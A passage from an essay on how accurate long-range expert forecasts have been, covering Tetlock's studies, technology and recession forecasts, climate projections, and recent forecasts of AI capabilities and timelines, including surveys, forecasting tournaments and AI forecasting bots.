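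Suppose the doctor sees a 90% chance that the drug becomes lethal somewhere between 0 and 1,000 mg, with every dose in that range equally likely to be the threshold, and a 10% chance that the whole range is safe. The first 100 mg then carries a 9% risk. A patient who survives 500 mg should conclude that the chance of a lethal dose in the range has fallen from 90% to 82%. But the risk from the next 100 mg has risen to 16%, because the threshold, if there is one, must lie between 500 and 1,000 mg. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten mentions a study of the same effect in fruitless searches, such as waiting for a bus that may not be coming.

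Laplace's rule treats trials as repetitions of each other, so each safe trial lowers the estimated risk of the next. That is reasonable for someone who takes the same dose of a drug every day, but not for someone who keeps raising the dose. Companies train each generation of AI to do more than the last, so the safety of current models is only modest evidence that much stronger ones will be safe.

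However, the example assumes that a lethal dose exists. The doctor knows in advance that any drug is poisonous in a large enough quantity, but nobody knows whether AI has a comparable threshold. Several commenters object that Alexander has assumed what he needs to prove, and one asks how many safe doses it would take for the doctor to admit that the drug is harmless. If the doctor would give the same warning about every drug at every dose, the patient learns nothing from it.

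Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, makes the same complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. It likens him to Ehrlich and asks for the latest date at which he would admit he was wrong. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* quotes the literary critic Frank Kermode's observation that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited".

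Alexander replies with the example of Fidel Castro. People wrongly predicted the Cuban leader's death year after year, but their mistakes were no reason to think him immortal. If he had lived to 150, though, they would have had to reconsider. With life tables, we can say in advance which age would be surprising. Another commenter points out that no such table exists for AI, and it isn't even obvious whether the "dose" should be time, computing power or the amount of training data.

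### What a warner should say in advance

A warner can answer the objection by supplying a rough version of the missing table, which names an event that others can measure, the date or level of AI capability by which it should happen, and its probability. The warner should also state which policies the forecast assumes, so that nobody can later credit a precaution that was never taken, and which results would lower the estimate and by how much.

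For example, someone might give a 30% chance that fewer than 70% of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have jobs in 2035 if governments do not restrict AI. The figure has been about 80% in recent years. If it were still near 80% in 2035, that would be only weak evidence against the warner, who gave a 70% chance that it would not fall that far. But if ten independent warnings at 30% all failed, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen less than 3% of the time if the probabilities were right. Rifkin met part of this standard by giving a deadline of one generation, so Partridge can show that he was wrong.

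People who offer reassurance should meet the same standard, and Partridge does not. He predicts that people displaced by AI will find new work, provided the economy has secure property rights, open markets, the rule of law and suitable education. But he names no employment rate or date at which he would give up this view. If mass unemployment came, he could blame governments for interfering with markets.

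## How accurate long-range expert forecasts have been

To learn how often experts are right, researchers have to score every forecast in a set chosen without regard to how they turned out, rather than rely on famous mistakes such as Ehrlich's. Accuracy has varied enormously between these sets, and how far ahead the experts were looking explains less of the difference than one might expect. Economists have missed nearly every recession a year ahead, while specialists in nuclear weapons foresaw fairly well which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 25 years.

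### Political experts and the dart-throwing chimpanzee

The study that critics of experts cite most is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), on which the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years. In it, 284 experts gave more than 82,000 probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that for each question they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election.

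In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that uses how often such events happen as its forecast. The book is famous for supposedly showing that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, deny that it showed this.

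Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by the grantmaker's researcher Luke Muehlhauser, reproduces the average scores:

| Forecasters and horizon | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, usually 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, usually 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

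The calibration error is an average squared gap, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, so higher is better. The Brier score combines them:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

The uncertainty term depends only on how common the events are. Always forecasting the average frequency gives zero calibration error and zero discrimination, so forecasters beat that rule only if their discrimination exceeds their calibration error. The experts beat it by 0.004 on short-term questions and lost to it by 0.005 on longer ones. The comparison slightly disadvantages the experts, because nobody knows the exact frequency in advance.

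The experts' short-term forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, so they had some predictive skill. But their probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average, which cancelled most of its benefit.

Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out. The table shows only a small decline, from 16% of the variation to 13%. The book scored too few forecasts beyond five years to show whether such forecasts are hopeless.

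In his next study, the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock looked for people and methods that forecast more accurately. Thousands of volunteers competed in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and the project called those with the best records superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues' *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that replacing the tournament's probability forecasts with coarse categories made them less accurate, and not only on questions with short horizons.

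Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were close to chance at predicting which events would happen. Superforecasters were well above chance, and roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but a year is too short to show much about how well people can forecast the effects of a policy meant to last decades.

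### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock had also put some much longer questions to a few of his participants. In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored about 6,500 probabilities. They compared the participants with a rule that always predicts no change and a rule that always states the actual frequency of change. These are the Brier scores:

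| Subject and horizon | "No change" | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists had half the error of the frequency rule, even though the rule used numbers nobody could have known in advance. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster also thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North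 Korea did so in 2006.

Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other participants, although both groups beat the simple rules. Borders also change slowly, so slow change alone does not give experts an advantage. The difference is plausibly because a nuclear programme requires years of work that outsiders can partly observe, while a border may move because a government suddenly collapses.

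This is the best evidence of skill at such long range, but there is not much of it. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and two of them count in both the 1988 and the 1997 results. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked easy questions and that the period was calm. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with no options between 0 and 10%. These conditions make the specialists' success more impressive but their estimates of rare events very rough.

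In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. A war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average score of 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the others (lower is better). A good record in ordinary years is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

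Participants also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most participants who started at 10% or more gave estimates for longer periods that were below what this formula implies. Averaging many people's forecasts reduced the error, most of all at 25 years.

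### Old forecasts of new technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists to rate the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

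Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected about that share to come true, though the wording leaves some doubt. If so, they were extremely overconfident. Someone who gives each of a hundred forecasts a 90% chance and sees 45 come true has a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving each a 50% chance.

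The 1967 forecasts were much more accurate for computers and communications, where about 80% were right, than for other fields, where fewer than half were. Albright attributes this to trends already under way in 1967, when the capabilities of these technologies were rising steadily and their costs were falling. A forecaster could extend those trends without knowing how engineers would sustain them, as chipmakers did with Moore's Law.

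In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, US Army scientists Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior Army technologists rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

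These results seem to conflict with an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer ones. But that study counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year, with a margin of 30% of the forecast period on either side. An event predicted for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist somewhere in the world by 2020, at least as a tested prototype, and they gave partial credit.

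The two studies together suggest that experts are better at foreseeing whether a technology will arrive than when. Fye and colleagues came to the same conclusion from their own data, in which expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. Dates matter a great deal for steering because a government that retrains drivers fifteen years before self-driving lorries arrive has wasted most of the money, even if it correctly predicted that they would arrive.

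The score of 0.76 also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction. A forecaster who made three safe predictions and missed everything else could get a perfect score. There is also no simple benchmark for how hard the predictions were. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) nevertheless recommend such forecasts to NATO for research planning. That seems reasonable for choosing promising lines of research, since a planner can fund several and drop the ones that fail.

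Muehlhauser found problems in nearly every record of long-range forecasts he looked at. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most forecasts gave no probabilities, and the forecasters often had no reason to expect that anyone would check them. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts but judged that it, too, supported no major conclusions. One of those forecasts, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. The error was fairly small, but the forecast counted as a failure in the study because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

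Small samples are another difficulty. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which 13 of 18 predictions (72%) about mental health care proved right after 30 years, but someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

Nearly all the technology studies score forecasts by whether a device exists or how widely people have adopted it. Kahn and Wiener correctly foresaw that businesses would use computers everywhere, but no one could infer from this whether clerks would earn more or less. Smith's planner of 1870 had the same difficulty. Good records in these studies are therefore evidence that people can foresee some of what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence that they can foresee its effect on wages.

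### Recessions and long-run growth

Economists' growth forecasts are much easier to score, because they are published on a regular schedule and can soon be checked against official statistics. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) describes an earlier study by Loungani of 63 countries up to 1999. Output fell in 72 cases, and in 70 of them the average private forecast in April of the previous year had been for growth.

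An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined recession forecasts for 1992 to 2014. Private forecasts made in April of the year before missed 148 of 153 recessions, and the International Monetary Fund's forecasts missed 147. The private forecasters gave only 8 false alarms in more than 1,100 country-years of growth. In October of the recession year, they still expected growth in 35 of the 153 cases.

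The figures make the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. A forecast of 1% growth doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks a recession is. Countries are in recession only about 12% of the time, so growth is usually the best guess, even for someone who sees a 30% chance of a recession.

But An and colleagues also found that forecasters revised their numbers in small steps in the same direction. If they had made full use of each piece of news, their next revision would have been as likely to go up as down. They missed strong booms in the same way, so general optimism can't explain the pattern. They seem reluctant to forecast growth far from normal. They had a similar habit once a recession began. In *Growth in Spring*, An and Loungani (2020) found that when a recession continued into a second year, 90% of the forecasts had predicted a recovery.

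Economists can also predict recessions that never come. *Economists revise U.S. recession forecast* (Rugaber, 2023) reported that 58% of 48 business economists expected an American recession that year. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics had put the probability of a recession within twelve months at 100%, according to *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (Axios, 2023). The economy kept growing, so that forecast received the worst possible Brier score. The OECD (2025) later described a recession-warning algorithm called Doombot, which builds a separate model for each country and averages the predictions of many equations. The averaging makes it more accurate on data it was not fitted to.

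Small errors in a forecast of average growth compound over a century, which makes long-run income hard to predict even though booms and slumps partly cancel out. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus surveyed economists about growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. The median forecast was about 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, people would be about 6.5 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010. If growth were one standard deviation lower, they would be about 2.4 times as rich, and if it were one standard deviation higher, about 17 times.

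Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, but they show how uncertain economists were about long-run growth even before the recent advances in AI. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth for the rest of the century, it would transform living standards, but the resulting growth rate would still be within the range these economists already considered plausible.

### Population and climate

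Demographers have done much better over similar periods. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000, which was about 3% too high. The actual number was about 6.1 billion. Errors for individual countries were larger, but they partly offset one another in the world total.

Population is relatively easy to predict, and even Ehrlich got India's growth nearly right. Open Philanthropy's review quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That total was only about 4% too high, though the forecast overstated the increase by roughly a tenth. It implied growth of about 1.8% a year, close to the rate at the time, so extending the existing trend would have been equally accurate. The accuracy of such projections shows that population is predictable, but not necessarily that demographers predict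 it much better than a simple extrapolation would.

Climate scientists could not rely on extrapolation in the same way, because the rapid warming of recent decades had hardly begun when they made their first projections. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming within the margin of error.

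A climate projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. James Hansen's main 1988 projection overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because it assumed too large an increase in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. Hausfather and colleagues tested the physics separately by comparing how much warming each model produced for a given change in these influences. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

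The second test scores a conditional forecast, which is also the kind a government needs for steering. Officials who want to know how a carbon tax will affect temperatures have to predict how people will respond to the tax, but they can rely on physics for the rest. Climate forecasts are the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody can foresee the effects of a change decades ahead. They work because carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way whatever people believe, so forecasts can affect emissions but not the physics.

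### Which of AI's effects resemble the predictable cases

Kahn and Wiener thought that large, long-run trends were easier to project than sequences of unique events, and the record mostly supports this. Forecasters have done well with quantities that change slowly, that add up the behaviour of many people, or that follow from a mechanism they understand, but badly with turning points and events that depend on a few decisions. The critics' second premise is therefore too broad as a claim about all long-range forecasts, but it could still be true of the forecasts needed to steer AI.

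Some of what a government needs to know about AI and work is as predictable as population. Labour statisticians know how many lorry drivers there are and how old they are, so they can estimate how many will retire in the next ten years. They can also estimate roughly how many people would need help if AI replaced drivers. The cost of that help is easier to predict than when it will be needed, since these figures don't show when AI will replace drivers.

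Total employment and labour's share of national income reflect the behaviour of millions of people and have usually changed slowly, so economists might forecast them fairly well if AI spreads gradually. But transformative AI would, by definition, change the economy greatly, and growth forecasters have done worst when the economy departed from its usual path. Their record in calm years is therefore a poor guide to how well they would foresee such a change.

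The effect of a tax on one kind of AI is even harder to forecast. Economists understand the mechanism, but the tax's effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which AI itself may change. They have no physical constant to rely on like the heat absorption of carbon dioxide in climate models. The outcome could also depend on what a few companies decide to build, and in that respect forecasting it is more like forecasting a border dispute than world population.

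Regular scoring is the one favourable condition that governments can create themselves. It reveals which forecasters are overconfident and how quickly their accuracy falls as they forecast further ahead, though it does not guarantee accuracy, as the recession forecasts show. A labour ministry could ask several groups each year for the probability that employment in translation, accounting and software will fall by a tenth within one, three and five years. It could score the first forecasts after twelve months, long before it had to decide whether to trust a forecast for 2050.

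## Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people can do. In 1985 they could not drive a taxi, clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation. A government that had based its labour policy on his forecast would have prepared for mass unemployment decades too early.

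Simon's forecast of twenty years fits a pattern. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions in which forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. The analysis covered few predictions, but if people gave the same answer in 1965, 1985 and 2005, their answers cannot have depended much on how far the research had come.

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on wages depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do, so errors like Simon's carry over into their work. In the past few years, however, most forecasters have, unlike Simon, underestimated AI's abilities.

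### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, 2,778 people took part in October 2023, up from about 700 in 2022. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 fourteen months later.

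The forecast date moved by thirteen years in little more than a year, so it was never precise enough to plan around. Some revision was reasonable, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and was surprising news.

The answers also depended on the wording. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the question about occupations also covers the time employers need to adopt the technology, but both questions asked only what would be feasible. Perhaps respondents pictured surgeons and plumbers when asked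 about occupations, and something more abstract when asked about tasks. Even when the definition stays the same, different ways of asking can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

A later survey, from December 2024, asked about progress in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent, among more than 1,000 researchers, expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The example given was the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from a foundation. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

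### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Surveys of this kind collect quick answers from busy people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for more effort. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and they tried to persuade one another as well as making forecasts. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

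| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have had a better score of 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress, but all four of these surprises came from fast progress. The four mistakes are not independent, though, because the same improvements in language models helped on every test.

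The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, but this seems to reflect greater optimism about technology more than a better understanding of AI. The same optimism seems to have made their climate forecasts less accurate. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Over questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate.

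Neither group's members could beat two very simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend method either.

The organisers also examined whether forecasters who did well on the 2024 questions were more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100. Either pattern would have been a reason to favour those forecasters' view, but the correlations were all close to zero. Policymakers therefore cannot yet use the tournament to decide whose view of 2100 to trust. Accuracy was also judged on only 38 questions over two or three years, though more answers will arrive in 2030.

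### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Todd scored forecasts against the eighteen months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd found that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

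He himself greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. He forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most panellists forecast lower scores. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

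Steady progress can look like a sudden jump on a test scored from 0 to 100%. If the odds that a model solves a given problem double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% rises by only two percentage points with the first doubling. The fifth doubling adds fifteen points and brings the score to about 40%, and five more bring it to 95%. Todd says he did not fully appreciate this effect. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

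The 94% was not easy to foresee by extending the trend in scores, because starting points a few weeks apart gave forecasts that differed by 36 percentage points. The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024 and about 41% a year later. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 91% in September 2026. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. Measured from that figure, the odds grew far more slowly during 2025, and the same calculation gives only 55%.

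Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who follow the subject closely. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, forecasting 88% when the best model scored 81%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. Respondents who expected human-level AI soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

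The same people predicted test scores well but were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Superforecasters underestimated revenue again in 2026. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed that figure by July.

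LEAP's own forecasts have had the same trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. One question asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, which the research organisation METR measures in hours of a human expert's time. The best model at the time could handle tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

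### When human-level AI will arrive

The panel still put human-level AI a long way off. LEAP defined it as AI that can do nearly all the work in every non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

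The experts' forecasts imply that the date by which human-level AI is as likely as not falls between 2050 and 2065. Their median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees by 2100 that human-level AI exists. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of human-level AI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. Their 75% date of 2065 depends on the same condition, so the chance by then is about 60%.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects something similar more than twenty years sooner. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon afterwards build superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* is therefore one of the few well-known forecasts of recent years that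 overestimated the pace of progress.

The group has revised its dates several times since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast date at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because new models had kept to a fast trend on METR's measure. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI can handle was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates.

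Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

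A report from METR influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

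When a measurement is this surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone trusted the old model completely and put the chance of such a speed-up at 4%. Suppose also that METR would report a speed-up 70% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After reading the report, that person should put the chance at only 23%. Lifland and colleagues gave the speed-up much more credence because they concluded that the model was wrong, although they could not establish why. Simpler calculations that did not depend on the model also supported them, such as extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Most of these gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Still, METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its estimate concerns only one company.

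Informed forecasters differ by two decades, which matters a great deal for steering. If the AI Futures Project is right, the point when Korinek and Stiglitz would switch from steering to redistribution might come before a new tax on automation had taken effect. There may be decades in which the tax could work if LEAP's median expert is right instead.

### Methods and their gaps

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of dating human-level AI. The dates below have all moved closer, though each method uses its own definition:

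| Method | Central date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 | Answers depend on the wording |
| Metaculus, a website that pools users' forecasts | About 2070 in 2020, about 2033 in early 2026 | Needs a target that is easy to check, which is usually also easier to reach |
| Models of computing power | About 2050 in 2020, about 2030 with newer data | Depend on assumptions about how much computing human-level AI requires |

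The models in the last row start with an estimate of the computing power that would match a human brain, then project when developers will be able to afford it. Their advantage is that anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to change. Later versions add the effect of AI on AI research, and their results depend mostly on how quickly AI can take over the researchers' work.

Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more credible because several independent methods show it. The methods are less independent than this suggests, because people who forecast on Metaculus read the surveys and the computing models, and everyone sees the same new systems come out. But the direction of the shift is hard to dismiss, since the scored forecasts in the tournament and on LEAP also underestimated the pace of progress.

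The most serious gap in the field is that no forecast of human-level AI has yet reached its target date. Forecasters have to show their skill by predicting benchmark scores instead, and leading benchmarks often become useless within two years because models score close to the maximum. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. A benchmark that is useful so briefly cannot show whether anyone can forecast AI ten years ahead. Some scores are also inflated because the questions had leaked into the models' training data.

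Another gap is that AI companies know best how much AI is speeding up their research, while outsiders mostly have to infer it. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure this in a standard way. They also want independent researchers to test the influential models, as researchers already do with climate models. Finally, they want more forecasts of intermediate milestones, which can be scored sooner.

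### AI systems as forecasters

AI might also make the forecasts. Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

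In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results from a benchmark that compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the conclusion. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems rely on market prices and so overreact when markets do. It cites a recent question about American interest rates, on which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company has an obvious interest in the dispute, and its claim that Metaculus' professionals always win by a large margin no longer holds, but it is right that the benchmark's questions are short-term.

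In the spring round, for example, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions, all about events due between January and May 2026. For questions like these, forecasters can usually start from recent news reports, opinion polls or market prices, but they have no regularly updated poll to start from when forecasting wages in 2050.

Testing AI on old long-range questions does not solve the problem either. If a researcher in 2026 asked a model to forecast, as if it were 1990, which occupations would shrink by 2015, the model's training data would already include what happened, and there is no reliable way to remove that knowledge. A fair test would require training a model only on text from before 1990, or waiting until 2051 to score 25-year forecasts made in 2026. Vivalt avoided this difficulty by using studies that came out after the models' training data ended, but this works only for results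 that arrive soon.

AI could still turn out to be good at long-range forecasting. It would probably avoid some purely arithmetical errors, such as not raising estimates enough for longer periods, as Tetlock's participants did. The proliferation specialists in the same study did well over 25 years because they understood what held countries back from building a nuclear bomb. A five-month tournament cannot measure whether language models understand the economy that well.

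### The direction of the errors

Most of the large errors in the scored forecasts, including those about the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the companies' revenue, came from expecting too little. Some recent forecasts erred the other way. *AI 2027* and the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified predicted faster progress than occurred, and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was far too early. Forecasters also tended to be right when they expected little effect on total output and employment so far, as Todd did.

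These errors are the opposite of Ehrlich's. He was certain of an upheaval that never came, while superforecasters gave AI a 2% chance of reaching a level that it then reached. Like them, though, Ehrlich underestimated a technology, in his case the new varieties of wheat and rice. Critics who cite him to show that experts exaggerate coming changes get little support from recent forecasts of AI's abilities, although they can fairly say that the experts were wrong.

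Forecasters cannot correct for this just by moving all their dates earlier. The errors share a cause, the acceleration after 2024, and many people have already adjusted to it, so the next large error could be in the other direction. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. The two kinds of error affect a government differently. If it prepares for capable AI that arrives late, it has spent money too soon. If it relies on a median forecast and the AI arrives decades early, as it did in mathematics, it will have to write its policies after employers have begun to use the technology. An early arrival also makes the critics' plan to repair the damage later harder to carry out.

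## Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth and jobs

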